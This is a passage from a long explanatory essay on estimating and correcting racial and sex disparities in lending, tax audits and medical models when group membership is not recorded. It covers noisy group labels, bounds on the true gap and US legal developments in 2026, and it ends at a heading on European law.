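Assuming that errors are random is a more serious problem. In the four-type example, guessing each person's most likely group gives exactly 30 percent of each group the wrong label. If the lender accepts types 2 and 4, it accepts 100 people with each label. The formula then gives 100 accepted members of b and a gap of zero, while the true gap is 20 points. The formula fails even though the lender knows the error rates exactly, because both the errors and the decision depend on the applicant's type.

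Celis and colleagues tested their method on Adult and COMPAS with random errors in 30 percent of one group's labels and 10 percent of the others'. The table gives accuracy, then the lowest group rate of favourable predictions divided by the highest. The targets are for this ratio.

| Method | Adult, by sex | Adult, by race | COMPAS, by sex | COMPAS, by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 80%, 0.31 | 80%, 0.68 | 67%, 0.78 | 67%, 0.66 |
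| Trusting the labels | 76%, 0.68 | 76%, 0.69 | 67%, 0.79 | 58%, 0.86 |
| Wang and colleagues | 70%, 0.73 | 76%, 0.84 | 59%, 0.90 | 56%, 0.89 |
| Celis and colleagues, target 0.7 | 77%, 0.74 | 79%, 0.80 | 67%, 0.79 | 66%, 0.73 |
| Celis and colleagues, target 0.9 | 76%, 0.85 | 76%, 0.88 | 63%, 0.86 | 55%, 0.91 |

With the strict target, predictions were little or no more accurate than always predicting the more common outcome. About 76 percent of people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so predicting that nobody earns more would be just as accurate. On COMPAS, predictions under the strict target by race were right 55 percent of the time, compared with about 53 percent for always predicting the more common outcome. The looser target kept more of the accuracy but didn't always improve fairness much.

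Celis and colleagues also measured fairness on test data with noisy group labels. Random errors in those labels make groups look more alike, so the ratios for the real groups were probably lower. The comparison with Wang and colleagues' method isn't quite fair either, because that method was set to equalise false positive rates. On that measure, it did clearly worse on Adult by sex but about as well on COMPAS by sex.

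### When only a few labels exist

A lender may instead have correct labels for very few people. In *Group Fairness with Uncertainty in Sensitive Attributes*, Shah, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained models on the Adult data with the recorded sex of only 100 people. However strict the fairness constraint was, a model that satisfied it for those 100 people could not get below a certain level of unfairness in the wider population.

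This is partly because a gap measured on so few people is unreliable. With 50 people in each group and half of each group accepted, the gap has a standard error of 10 percentage points. A model can therefore satisfy the constraint by fitting chance patterns in the sample.

Shah and colleagues make this harder by drawing random samples from the labelled people, with replacement, so that some people appear several times and others not at all. The model must satisfy the constraint in each sample as well as in the original set. With five extra samples, the model was nearly as fair in most tests as one trained with everyone's attribute, and it remained fairly accurate.

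The proof of strict fairness covers only demographic parity and normally distributed data, so the evidence for real data is experimental. The experiments with missing labels assume that they are missing at random. If instead rejected members of group b are less likely to answer a survey, every resample will have the same bias.

### What a sample with recorded groups can repair

A lender that chooses its cutoff from a validation sample with recorded groups, as Chen and colleagues do, can easily correct for the overconfident model. The lender sees that group b is 3.3 points ahead, so it accepts half of type 1 instead of two-thirds.

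The lender can also use the sample to remove the 20-point gap left by the calibrated model. That model gives types 1 to 4 bias scores of 2, 8, 8 and 1.3, when the correct scores are 3, 4, 4 and 2. The order is still correct, so if the lender keeps reversing decisions in that order until the measured gap is zero, it ends up with the best rule, which accepts two-thirds of type 1.

A sample can't make up for a model that ranks people in the wrong order. The lender might still reach parity, but it would reverse more decisions than necessary.

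The sample must also be large. To estimate the demographic parity gap with a standard error of 1 percentage point, a lender that accepts half of each group needs about 10,000 people if the groups are equally large, and nearly 28,000 if one group makes up a tenth of applicants. The lender should measure the final gap on people it didn't use to choose the cutoff.

### What a change in the population breaks

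All these guarantees depend on new applicants resembling the people in the data. If they don't, the gap can reopen even when every group probability is still correct. Suppose the lender uses the rule for exact parity and an advertising campaign doubles the number of type 4 applicants. The rule now accepts 69.7 percent of b and 76.2 percent of a. The lender can fix this without recording anyone's group by running LinearPost again on the new application forms.

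A change in the group probabilities is harder to detect. The overconfident model might have been correct when the lender trained it, before the group makeup of types 1 and 4 changed. The forms and the estimated gap would look the same as before, so only new data on people's groups would reveal the problem.

The lender can also break the guarantee by changing its rule. If more borrowers begin to default, it might raise everyone's threshold by 5 percentage points. In the four-type example, it would then accept only type 4, which is 10 percent of b and 40 percent of a, so the gap would grow from zero to 30 points. The increase would usually be smaller with more varied applicants. Xian and Zhao warn that changing the threshold doesn't preserve fairness and that the lender has to recompute the correction.

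Noise-tolerant training has the same weakness, because the lender has to learn the error rates from some population. Wang and colleagues leave the effect of a mismatch between the two datasets to future work. Diana and colleagues warn that an organisation relying on estimated groups may not notice when its data no longer match, and they recommend using such estimates only when it is impossible to collect the real attribute.

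A lender therefore needs new samples with recorded groups from time to time. The European exception for correcting bias complicates this because it requires the lender to delete the data once it has made the correction. To check the rule again a year later, the lender would have to ask a new set of applicants for their group membership.

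## What can be known about the true disparity when groups are not recorded?

A lender with a recent sample of recorded groups can measure its demographic parity gap by comparing the groups' acceptance rates. Without one, it has to use estimated group membership. These estimates can give the gap exactly if they use everything that affects the decision. If they use less, as BISG does, many different gaps fit the same data, and the lender needs an assumption or some recorded groups to narrow them down.

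### Counting guesses or adding up probabilities

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, compared two ways of estimating the gap. (The first author is Jiahao Chen, who did not work on the bias score.)

The thresholded estimator assigns people to a group if their probability of belonging to it is above a threshold, such as 0.5 or 0.8. It leaves out everyone else and compares the groups' acceptance rates. With two groups and a threshold of 0.5, it assigns each person to their more likely group.

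The weighted estimator leaves nobody out. It counts a person with a 0.6 probability of belonging to b as six-tenths of a member:

estimated acceptance rate of b = (sum of P(b|x) over accepted people) / (sum of P(b|x) over everyone)

The table applies both to the four-type example, with gaps in percentage points.

| Rule | True gap | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
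| Accept types 3 and 4 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Accept types 2 and 4 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 20 |

Under the original rule, the lender accepts everyone whose guessed group is a and rejects everyone whose guessed group is b. Measuring the gap with hard guesses therefore gives the largest possible value, and it counts the 60 accepted members of b as members of a. If the lender accepts types 2 and 4, the gap doesn't appear when measured with hard guesses, just as it didn't when the lender used them to make its decisions.

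Raising the threshold to 0.7 leaves only types 1 and 4. Both rules reject all of type 1 and accept all of type 4, so the estimated gap is 100 points under both. For the rule that accepts types 2 and 4, the thresholded estimate is therefore 0 or 100 points, depending on the threshold the analyst chose.

Weighting is exact here because everyone of the same type gets the same decision. If 60 percent of type 2 belong to b, then 60 percent of the accepted people of type 2 do too. More generally, Chen, Kallus and colleagues prove that with enough data and correct probabilities, the weighted estimator gives the true gap if the decision is independent of the group among people with the same inputs to the auxiliary model. This is always true when a model makes the decision and the auxiliary model uses all of that model's inputs.

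A lender that estimates group membership from the whole application form can measure the demographic parity gap of its own model. If it uses BISG instead, the measured gap may be wrong, because BISG uses only surnames and addresses, while the loan model also uses income and debts. Among applicants with the same surname and neighbourhood, those the lender accepts may belong disproportionately to one group.

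### When weighting fails

Suppose the auxiliary model estimates an applicant's group only from which of two neighbourhoods they live in. In an example from Chen, Kallus and colleagues, the lender favours members of group b over their neighbours, but most members of b live in the poor neighbourhood, where the lender accepts few people.

| Neighbourhood | Members of a | Share of a accepted | Members of b | Share of b accepted | Share of all accepted |
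|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 70 | 70% | 30 | 80% | 73% |
| Poor | 30 | 20% | 70 | 30% | 27% |

The lender accepts 55 percent of group a and 45 percent of group b, a gap of 10 points. Using hard guesses of group membership amounts to comparing the two neighbourhoods, which gives a gap of 46 points. The weighted estimator gives 18.4 points. It counts 70 percent of the people accepted in the rich neighbourhood as members of a, but only 49 of those 73 people (67 percent) are.

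The size of this error follows from a formula. Let z be the information that the auxiliary model uses, here the neighbourhood. Then

weighted gap = true gap − (average covariance) / (P(a) × P(b))

The covariance measures how closely belonging to a goes together with acceptance among people with the same z:

covariance at z = P(a|z) × P(b|z) × (acceptance rate of a at z − acceptance rate of b at z)

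In both neighbourhoods this is 0.7 × 0.3 × (−10), or −2.1 points. Each group is half of the population, so we divide by 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, to get −8.4. The weighted gap is therefore 10 + 8.4 = 18.4 points. If the lender had instead favoured members of a over their neighbours by 10 points, the weighted estimate would have been 8.4 points too low.

Chen, Kallus and colleagues found the second pattern in about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which record each applicant's race. They hid the recorded race and estimated it from the racial make-up of the applicant's census tract. Most people lived in tracts where lenders approved White applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, so the weighted estimator understated both approval gaps.

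The thresholded estimator overstated the disparities. Black and Hispanic applicants had lower approval rates in tracts where their group was a large majority than elsewhere, and a high threshold keeps only applicants from those tracts. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of people left out from 6.5 to 63 percent and made the overstatement worse. The lower threshold did better partly because two opposite errors offset each other, so it might not do better with other data.

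Earlier studies had found that BISG exaggerated racial gaps, and critics of the Ally settlement emphasized this. Chen, Kallus and colleagues think most of the exaggeration comes from using thresholds with geographic data. That seems likely, although they could not test BISG itself because the public mortgage data contain no surnames.

### What two separate tables leave open

Suppose 100 people named Jones in ZIP code 94122 apply for a loan, 47 of them are White, and the lender accepts 60. The lender could have accepted as few as 7 White applicants, if it accepted all 53 of the others, or as many as all 47. The lender's table doesn't record race and the census table doesn't record loan decisions. The number of White applicants accepted is therefore unidentifiable, meaning that neither a better estimator nor more data of either kind can determine where in this range it falls.

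Kallus and colleagues work out the range of gaps that fit both tables. For each value of z, the share of people who belong to a and get accepted is

at least the larger of 0 and P(a|z) + P(Ŷ=1|z) − 1

at most the smaller of P(a|z) and P(Ŷ=1|z)

Averaging these limits over the population and dividing by P(a) gives the lowest and highest possible acceptance rates for a. The remaining acceptances go to b. In the two-neighbourhood example, the lender accepts 100 people, and between 43 and 97 of them could belong to a, so the gap could be anything from −14 to 94 points. Kallus and colleagues prove that these limits can't be tightened without further assumptions.

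The range shrinks to a single value only if, at every z, either the group or the decision is certain. The four-type example meets this condition for demographic parity, because the lender accepts or rejects everyone in each type. It doesn't meet the condition for equal opportunity, which also depends on who repays. At one extreme, all the good borrowers in types 1 and 2 belong to b and all those in types 3 and 4 belong to a, so the lender accepts every good borrower in a and none in b. At the other extreme, it accepts 56 percent of a's good borrowers and 80 percent of b's. The gap in true positive rates could therefore be anywhere from −24 to 100 points, even though the demographic parity gap is known to be exactly 40. The earlier figure of 37.5 points was based on the assumption that the two groups repay equally often within each type, which the lender can't check with two separate tables.

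When Kallus and colleagues calculated the limits for a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications, every range included both the true gap and zero, whether they estimated race from the applicant's county, income or both. Sampling uncertainty was small, so a larger sample would hardly have narrowed the ranges.

They also assumed smoothness, meaning that race and loan decisions are related in similar ways at similar incomes. With income as the only clue to race, this was enough to show that White applicants were approved at a higher rate than Black applicants or at about the same rate. The size of that gap remained unclear, as did the direction of the gap between White and Asian applicants.

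The limits were more useful in a medical example. Doctors have to adjust the dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, for each patient. Kallus and colleagues used records of 4,891 White, Black and Asian patients to build a model that recommends a high or low dose. They then asked how often the model recommended a high dose to patients in each group who needed one.

Two genes that affect the right dose also vary with race. Estimating race from these genes was enough to show that the model served Asian patients who needed a high dose worse than it served others. Adding the patients' current medications narrowed the limits on the disparity enough to show that the model did better for Black patients than for the rest. It remained unclear whether the model did better for White or Black patients.

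The extremes of these ranges often require implausible behaviour. The limit of 94 points in the neighbourhood example would require the lender to accept every member of group a in the rich neighbourhood but only 3 of the 30 members of group b there. An analyst could reasonably rule this out, but only with evidence from outside the two tables.

### Narrower limits from a few recorded groups

A small sample with recorded groups can provide some of that evidence. In *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, Elzayn, Black and colleagues combine the weighted estimator with a second one and use such a sample to check whether the true gap lies between the two estimates.

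The second estimator fits a straight line to the decisions against each person's estimated probability of belonging to group a. The slope is the predicted difference in acceptance rates between people who certainly belong to group a and people who certainly don't.

Suppose the two neighbourhoods are as before, but the lender now accepts 60 percent of group a and 50 percent of group b in the rich one, and 55 and 45 percent in the poor one. The true gap is 12 points. Group a makes up 70 percent of the rich neighbourhood and 30 percent of the poor one, so the lender accepts 57 percent of people in the rich neighbourhood and 48 percent in the poor one. Acceptance rises by 9 points as group a's share rises by 40 points, so the slope is 9/0.4, or 22.5 points. The weighted estimate is 3.6 points.

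The error in the linear estimate also depends on a covariance:

linear gap = true gap + (average covariance of decision and estimated probability within each true group) / (variance of the estimated probability)

The weighted estimate is too low if, among people with the same estimated probability, the lender accepts members of a more often than members of b. The linear estimate is too high if, within each true group, the lender accepts people more often when their estimated probability of belonging to a is higher. If both patterns hold, the true gap lies between the two estimates. If both are reversed, the true gap still lies between them, but the weighted estimate is the upper limit.

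In this example both are true, so the gap is between 3.6 and 22.5 points. The method of Kallus and colleagues gives a range from −51 to 69 points.

In the earlier example, where the lender favoured members of b over their neighbours, the two covariances have opposite signs. Both estimates, 18.4 and 115 points, are then above the true gap of 10, so an analyst who skips the check could report a range that excludes it.

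Elzayn, Black and colleagues tested the method on voters in six Southern states. A model predicted who would vote in 2016, and they estimated the gaps between Black and other voters in its predictions and error rates. For each state they used 150,000 voters with estimated race, and recorded race for only 1,500 of them. Allowing for sampling error, the limits contained the true gap in every test. They were 3.8 times narrower on average than those of Kallus and colleagues, and almost always narrow enough to show the direction of the gap.

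On the COMPAS criminal records, the limits were only 1.7 times narrower on average, even though the sample included the recorded race of half of the 1,226 people.

A small sample with recorded groups can also measure the gap directly. If a quarter of the 1,500 voters are Black and the model predicts that half of each group will vote, the gap has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. That is precise enough for many purposes, so comparing the method with limits that use no recorded groups makes it look more valuable than it is. The method has a clearer advantage when the gap is small or when the people with recorded groups don't represent the whole population. In the second case, it helps that the signs of two covariances are more likely than the exact size of a gap to be the same in another population.

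The limits can also constrain training. Elzayn, Black and colleagues trained models on data from Florida voters so that the linear estimate stayed within a target and the covariances kept the required signs. On new voters, the average true gap met the target in all 12 tests. A model trained to be fair only on the voters with recorded race never met it. The constrained models' accuracy varied across tests but was often similar to that of other methods.

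### Race and tax audits

The largest application of this method concerns the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which doesn't record taxpayers' race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the 780,000 audits that followed. They used first names, surnames and neighbourhoods to estimate the probability that the main person filing each return was Black.

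The audit rate for Black taxpayers was 0.81 percentage points higher than the rate for everyone else by the weighted estimate, and 1.34 points higher by the linear estimate. Even the lower figure is a large difference, since the IRS audited only 0.54 percent of taxpayers overall. By these estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

To check that the true disparity lay between the two estimates, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include race. Among taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black, the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often. Within each race, it audited people more often if their names and neighbourhoods gave them a higher estimated probability of being Black. Both covariances were therefore positive, as the method requires. The limits of Kallus and colleagues were too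 wide to establish whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more or less often than others.

The national result depends on these signs being the same outside North Carolina and among people who are not registered to vote. It also requires calibrated probabilities. The probabilities seemed slightly too low for people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers, so the researchers tried several recalibrations. Other ways of estimating race led to similar conclusions. I think the direction of the gap is well established but its exact limits are less certain.

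The estimates were also good enough to investigate the cause of the disparity. Among people claiming the credit, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others, and it audited them more often even when they had underreported similar amounts of tax. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers to simulate other ways of choosing whom to audit. Choosing audits to find wrongly claimed credits led to more audits of Black claimants, while choosing them to find the most underreported tax led to fewer, because the largest sums came disproportionately from non-Black taxpayers who hid business income.

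### Measuring a gap with poor guesses

Sometimes an analyst has only guessed groups, without probabilities. If the errors are independent of the decision among people with the same true group and outcome, the measured gap is smaller than the true gap by a fixed factor:

measured gap = true gap × (share of guessed a who belong to a + share of guessed b who belong to b − 1)

Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues showed in 2021 that under this assumption, the most accurate group classifier is not necessarily the best one for measuring a gap. The lender in the earlier example accepts 80 of a's 100 good borrowers and 40 of b's, so the true gap is 40 points. A classifier that guesses wrongly for 20 members of each group is 80 percent accurate. The factor is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, so the measured gap is 0.6 × 40 = 24 points.

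Another classifier misclassifies 60 members of b and no members of a. It is only 70 percent accurate, but everyone it assigns to b belongs to b, and 100 of the 160 people it assigns to a belong to a. The factor is 1 + 0.625 − 1 = 0.625, and the measured gap is 25 points, slightly closer to the true gap. For a fixed number of errors, the best classifier for this purpose splits them between the groups as unequally as possible, a result that Bharti and colleagues call counter-intuitive.

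If the analyst knows how often the guesses are wrong, correcting for the errors is better than choosing a classifier that keeps the distortion small. Quantification methods make this correction. A simple one, adjusted counting, uses the same formula as Celis and colleagues to work backwards from the labels, but takes the error rates from the set of people being counted.

In the four-type example, suppose the lender accepts types 2 and 4 and labels type 2 as b and type 4 as a. Among those accepted, 25 percent of b's members and 33.3 percent of a's members have the wrong label. With these rates, the formula correctly gives 80 accepted members of b.

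The 30 percent error rate for all applicants hid this gap, so Fabris and colleagues estimate the share of each group separately among accepted and rejected people. The analyst needs a sample with recorded groups and the same features as the lender's data, in order to run the lender's model on it. The sample doesn't need to include repayment.

Adjusted counting also works when the mix of groups has changed since the analyst collected the sample, as long as the error rates within each group stay the same. If only 45 percent of next year's accepted applicants were labeled b, the formula would give a true share of 28 percent. The weighted estimator would be wrong here because the old probabilities would no longer be calibrated.

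In 2023, Zhu, Yao and co-authors proposed a correction that can find the error rates without any recorded groups. They argue that "weak proxies", meaning inaccurate guesses, are enough to measure fairness and better for privacy. The method needs three separate guesses for each person, with errors that are independent once the true group is known. The analyst can use how often the three guesses agree and disagree to work out how often each is wrong, then correct the counts as before. With two groups, there are seven unknowns (the size of one group and two error rates for each guess), and the patterns of agreement supply seven numbers to solve for them.

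On COMPAS, guesses of group membership that were only about 69 percent accurate were good enough. But it is hard to find classifiers whose errors are independent. Three classifiers that all use a person's address will tend to be wrong about the same people and look more accurate than they are because they agree so often.

### A ceiling on the equalized odds gap

Bharti and colleagues consider a lender or hospital that has outcomes but no recorded groups, and receives a group classifier with known error rates from another organisation. They calculate the largest disparity between groups that the classifier's errors could hide, without assuming which people it gets wrong.

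Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, and the classifier labels 20 members of group b as a and 20 members of group a as b, so each type of error affects 2 percent of all applicants. Of the 500 applicants who would repay, the classifier assigns 250 to each group. The lender accepts 200 from each, so the measured gap in true positive rates is zero.

In the worst case, all 40 wrong guesses concern people who would repay, and the lender accepts the 20 who really belong to a and rejects the 20 who really belong to b. It then accepts 220 of the 250 people in a who would repay (88 percent) and 180 of the 250 in b (72 percent), so the true gap is 16 percentage points. Errors in 4 percent of the guesses can have this much effect because they might all concern people who would repay, and equal opportunity compares only those people.

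For the general formula, let r_a and r_b be the shares of all applicants who would repay and whose guessed groups are a and b. Let U_a be the share of all applicants wrongly guessed to be in a, let U_b be the share wrongly guessed to be in b, and let D = U_b − U_a. The true gap, a's rate minus b's, is then between

M − U_a × K and M + U_b × K

where

K = 1/(r_a + D) + 1/(r_b − D)

M = (rate for guessed a) × r_a/(r_a + D) − (rate for guessed b) × r_b/(r_b − D)

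In the example, D is 0, K is 8 and M is 0, so the limits are −16 and 16 points. The same formula works for false positive rates if r_a and r_b count the people who would not repay.

The formula requires each guessed group to contain at least as many accepted people, and at least as many rejected people, as wrongly guessed people. Here, the acceptance rate among good borrowers in each guessed group must be between 8 and 92 percent. The lender can check this condition with its own data, which it can't do for assumptions about independence. The condition did not hold in Californian data on public health insurance, where the model had so few false positives that Bharti and colleagues could not calculate a ceiling for the false positive rate.

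The largest possible true gap rises quickly with the classifier's error rate. If the classifier wrongly assigned 7.5 percent of applicants in each direction, or 15 percent in total, which is close to BISG's error rate among Florida voters, the true gap could be 60 points even when the measured gap is zero.

### Why equal rates for the guessed groups may not be best

If the classifier makes equally many errors in each direction, the lender gets the lowest ceiling on the true disparity by giving the guessed groups equal rates. If the errors are unequal, the lender can get a lower ceiling by giving them different rates.

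Suppose all 40 errors are now in the same direction, so the classifier guesses b for 40 members of a but classifies every member of b correctly. The lender again accepts 80 percent of good borrowers in each guessed group. In the worst case, those 40 people are all good borrowers. If the lender accepts them all, a's true rate is 6.6 points above b's. If it rejects them all, a's rate is 69.0 percent and b's is 95.2 percent, so a is 26.3 points behind. The possible gaps run from −26.3 to 6.6 points, and the ceiling is 26.3.

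The lender can move the middle of this range to zero by accepting 91.4 percent of good borrowers guessed to be in a and still accepting 80 percent of those guessed to be in b. The true gap is then between −16.4 and 16.4 points. The general condition for the lowest ceiling is

M = −(D × K)/2

This gives the guessed groups equal rates when D is 0. Bharti and colleagues add the condition to the method of Hardt and colleagues, which they then use to search for the most accurate way to meet it. In simulated data with a one-sided error of 4 percent, equalising rates across the guessed groups gave a higher upper bound on the false positive gap than leaving the model unchanged.

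A lender would find it hard to explain to its customers why it accepts good borrowers at different rates, based on their guessed group, to protect against a pattern of errors that may not exist. The ceiling limits gaps against group a and group b equally, so it can also lead the lender to favour the group that has historically been better off.

### The chest X-ray test

Bharti and colleagues tried the correction on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. One model predicted whether an X-ray showed any abnormal condition, and the sex classifier described earlier supplied the guessed groups. The classifier mistook one sex for the other in about 0.8 percent of images and made the opposite mistake in about 1.5 percent.

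Before correction, the true positive rates for men and women could differ by at most about 10 percentage points. The correction lowered this limit to about 6 points, with a small loss of accuracy. Equalising the rates across guessed sexes left a higher limit, because the errors in the guesses were unequal. A hospital that had never recorded sex could therefore state that its gap was at most about 6 points, if the classifier was equally accurate for its own patients.

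But a lower ceiling does not necessarily mean a smaller true gap. Here, equalising the guessed sexes left the smaller true gap, though a hospital without recorded sex could have calculated only the ceiling.

That is a good reason to report the ceiling, but a weaker reason to change decisions to lower it. A regulator that wants a guarantee may prefer a gap of at most 6 points to one that is probably smaller but could be 10. But the true gap affects patients, and a correction aimed at the worst case can widen it. If the hospital can ask even a few hundred patients their sex, it can check which correction works better before using either.

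## Does acting on an estimate avoid the legal and privacy objections?

Estimating race instead of recording it doesn't clearly avoid either objection. In the United States, a lender that lowers its threshold for applicants who are probably Black may be treating people differently because of race, even if it never learns anyone's race. In the European Union, a stored estimate of someone's ethnicity probably has the same legal protection as a recorded answer. Many people would dislike a company guessing their race at least as much as being asked for it.

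US law recognises two kinds of discrimination: disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait, and disparate impact, which means using a neutral practice that burdens one group more without sufficient justification. A lender that uses estimated race to correct its decisions is trying to reduce disparate impact, but the correction may itself be disparate treatment. No court appears to have decided whether a lender may use these estimates in individual credit decisions, so lawyers on both sides argue from related cases.

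### The argument that it is disparate treatment

In the four-type example at exact parity, the estimated probability of group membership alone can change a lending decision. An applicant with a 45 percent chance of repaying gets a loan if their probability of belonging to group b is 60 percent, but is refused if it is 40 percent.

The lender could argue that it relied on surnames and addresses, not race. The 2026 amendments to Regulation B weaken this argument, even though they remove disparate-impact liability. Under the CFPB's new commentary, neutral criteria are still illegal if they are proxies for a protected trait "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals". This wording fairly describes an auxiliary model for race, and it covers intent to help as well as intent to harm.

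An older part of the commentary forbids lenders to discriminate because of the race of people who live near the property that secures a loan. This is a particular problem for BISG, which gives someone named Williams a higher probability of being Black partly because the neighbours are Black.

Two Supreme Court cases suggest that acting on an estimate of race would not avoid the legal objection. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because no Black candidate had scored high enough for immediate promotion. The Court held that this was disparate treatment, which the city could have justified only with strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions and warned that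 "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". That constitutional rule doesn't bind private lenders, but a court could easily apply the same reasoning to them.

Employers face a more explicit rule. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has prohibited them from adjusting scores or using different cutoffs on employment tests because of race or sex. Weighted thresholds come close to doing this.

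The legal scholars Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang concluded in 2020 that courts would probably treat many fairness corrections as "algorithmic affirmative action". They thought cases on government contracts offered a narrow way to defend these corrections, because they let an organisation use race to remedy its own past discrimination. But the organisation would have to show how much of today's gap it had caused. The bias score can't help show this, because it depends only on the size of the gap.

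### The argument that it is lawful

Defenders of corrections also rely on *Ricci*. New Haven changed the rules after candidates had studied for the exam and taken it. The Court added that an employer may consider race when it designs a test, to give everyone a fair opportunity. Pauline Kim, a law professor, argued in 2022 that removing bias from a model is more like designing a test than changing the rules afterward. She reasoned that nobody is entitled to benefit from a model's errors, so correcting them doesn't wrong anyone.

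This argument works well for a model like the one Coots and colleagues trained, which overestimated the risk of lending to women. A lender could correct that estimate without being unfair to men. The argument works less well for demographic parity. In the four-type example, the repayment estimates are exactly right, and the lender knowingly makes more mistakes to narrow the gap between groups.

Jason Bent, another legal scholar, argued more broadly in 2020 that both civil rights statutes and the Constitution leave room for race-aware algorithms. The later Harvard decision makes his constitutional argument harder to sustain.

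Courts have also let officials consider race when choosing a neutral rule. In *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), an appeals court allowed a New York county to redesign its police exam so that it would exclude fewer minority candidates. The county gave every candidate the same exam and marked it the same way. In 2023, another appeals court upheld a new admissions policy at a selective Virginia high school, although critics said the school board had adopted it to change the racial mix. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

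A lender can do something similar by choosing a less discriminatory model. Several models often predict repayment about equally well but accept different people. Emily Black and co-authors argued in 2024 that companies should have a legal duty to look for such alternatives. The lender would use estimated race to compare the racial gaps under each model, then apply the one with the smallest gaps without estimating any new applicant's race.

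The table lists four uses of estimated race, roughly from the least to the most legally risky.

| Use of estimated race | Calculated for each new applicant? | Closest legal comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the gap | No | Regulators' own examinations |
| Choose between models | No | Redesigning an exam |
| Retrain with different error penalties | No | Disputed |
| Adjust each applicant's threshold | Yes | Adjusting scores by race |

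Yang and colleagues proved that the last two can produce the same decisions. A rejected applicant would have equal reason to complain about either, but a court might distinguish them because only the last one estimates the applicant's own race.

Some commenters on the CFPB's rule were only partly right to argue that credit, unlike university admission, is not zero-sum, so a lender can help one group without hurting another. In the example, the lender could accept type 2 and leave every other decision alone. The gap would fall from 40 points to 30, accuracy from 65 to 62.5 percent, and nobody would lose a loan. But if the lender could only add loans, it would have to accept everyone to reach parity.

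### The law in late 2026

The CFPB's amendments to Regulation B took effect on July 21, 2026. The bureau reasoned that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act contains no language about effects. By contrast, the Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and the Supreme Court relied on those words in 2015 when it allowed disparate impact claims about housing. The bureau also worried that lenders would balance their approvals by race to avoid being sued.

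Opponents point to the act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that the Supreme Court used the same phrase in 1971, in the case that established disparate impact, and that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the act to intentional discrimination. The bureau replies that the 1971 decision used "on the basis of" and "because of" interchangeably. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the act covers disparate impact. Two appeals courts have accepted that it does, but with little analysis of its wording.

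Some commenters asked the bureau to confirm that lenders may still use estimated race to check their own compliance. The bureau declined, saying such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. So there is no federal ban on BISG audits, but lenders have no assurance that the audits are legally safe.

The alliance filed its case in Washington, D.C., in May, together with another nonprofit and two consulting firms. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and the two sides will file arguments until January 12, 2027. The losing side will probably appeal. Rouzer of the National Consumer Law Center reported that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second case on October 29.

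On August 7, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that it would no longer bring disparate impact cases either. In the announcement, Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that such claims push "businesses to make race-based decisions in order to avoid liability". The agency also changed the obligations in three earlier settlements, according to Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims*. The FTC will still pursue disparate treatment in lending, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026).

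Later that month, seven federal agencies withdrew a 2022 statement that had encouraged special purpose credit programs. Orrick's *Agencies jointly rescind 2022 interagency statement on special purpose credit programs* (2026) reports that the agencies wanted to stop lenders from relying on it to discriminate.

These agencies can't repeal statutes, so people can still bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act for housing, including mortgages, and under Title VII for jobs. The FTC's policy statement doesn't override state law either. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states that still recognise disparate impact in lending. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest. The state alleged that Earnest's model had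 disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, partly by using the average loan default rate at an applicant's college.

### What lenders now have reason to do

Before 2026, a car lender with a large approval gap risked a federal disparate impact case. Federal agencies are now unlikely to challenge the gap itself and more likely to challenge a lender that closes it by adjusting decisions for estimated race. Applicants who lose loans because of the adjustment could also sue. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that members of majority groups don't face a higher standard of proof in employment discrimination cases.

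A lender that stops correcting is also fairly safe under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act if the plaintiffs win, because the act protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later overturns the rule. But this protection doesn't apply under state law or the Fair Housing Act, so a national lender with a single model still has reason to test that model.

It is not yet clear how lenders will respond. One commenter told the CFPB that banks would hardly change their compliance programs, because states and private plaintiffs could still sue. But the two consulting firms in the Washington case, BLDS and SolasAI, say they have already lost work testing lenders' models. The firms have an interest in emphasising these losses because they need to show harm to sue. Still, it is plausible that some lenders are cutting back on testing.

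A lender that still wants to narrow a gap can reduce its legal risk by switching to a less discriminatory model. This will usually close less of the gap than adjusting each threshold would, because the lender is limited to models that predict repayment about as well as the old one. Switching also doesn't rule out a claim that the lender chose the new model to favour a group.

### Inferred data in European law

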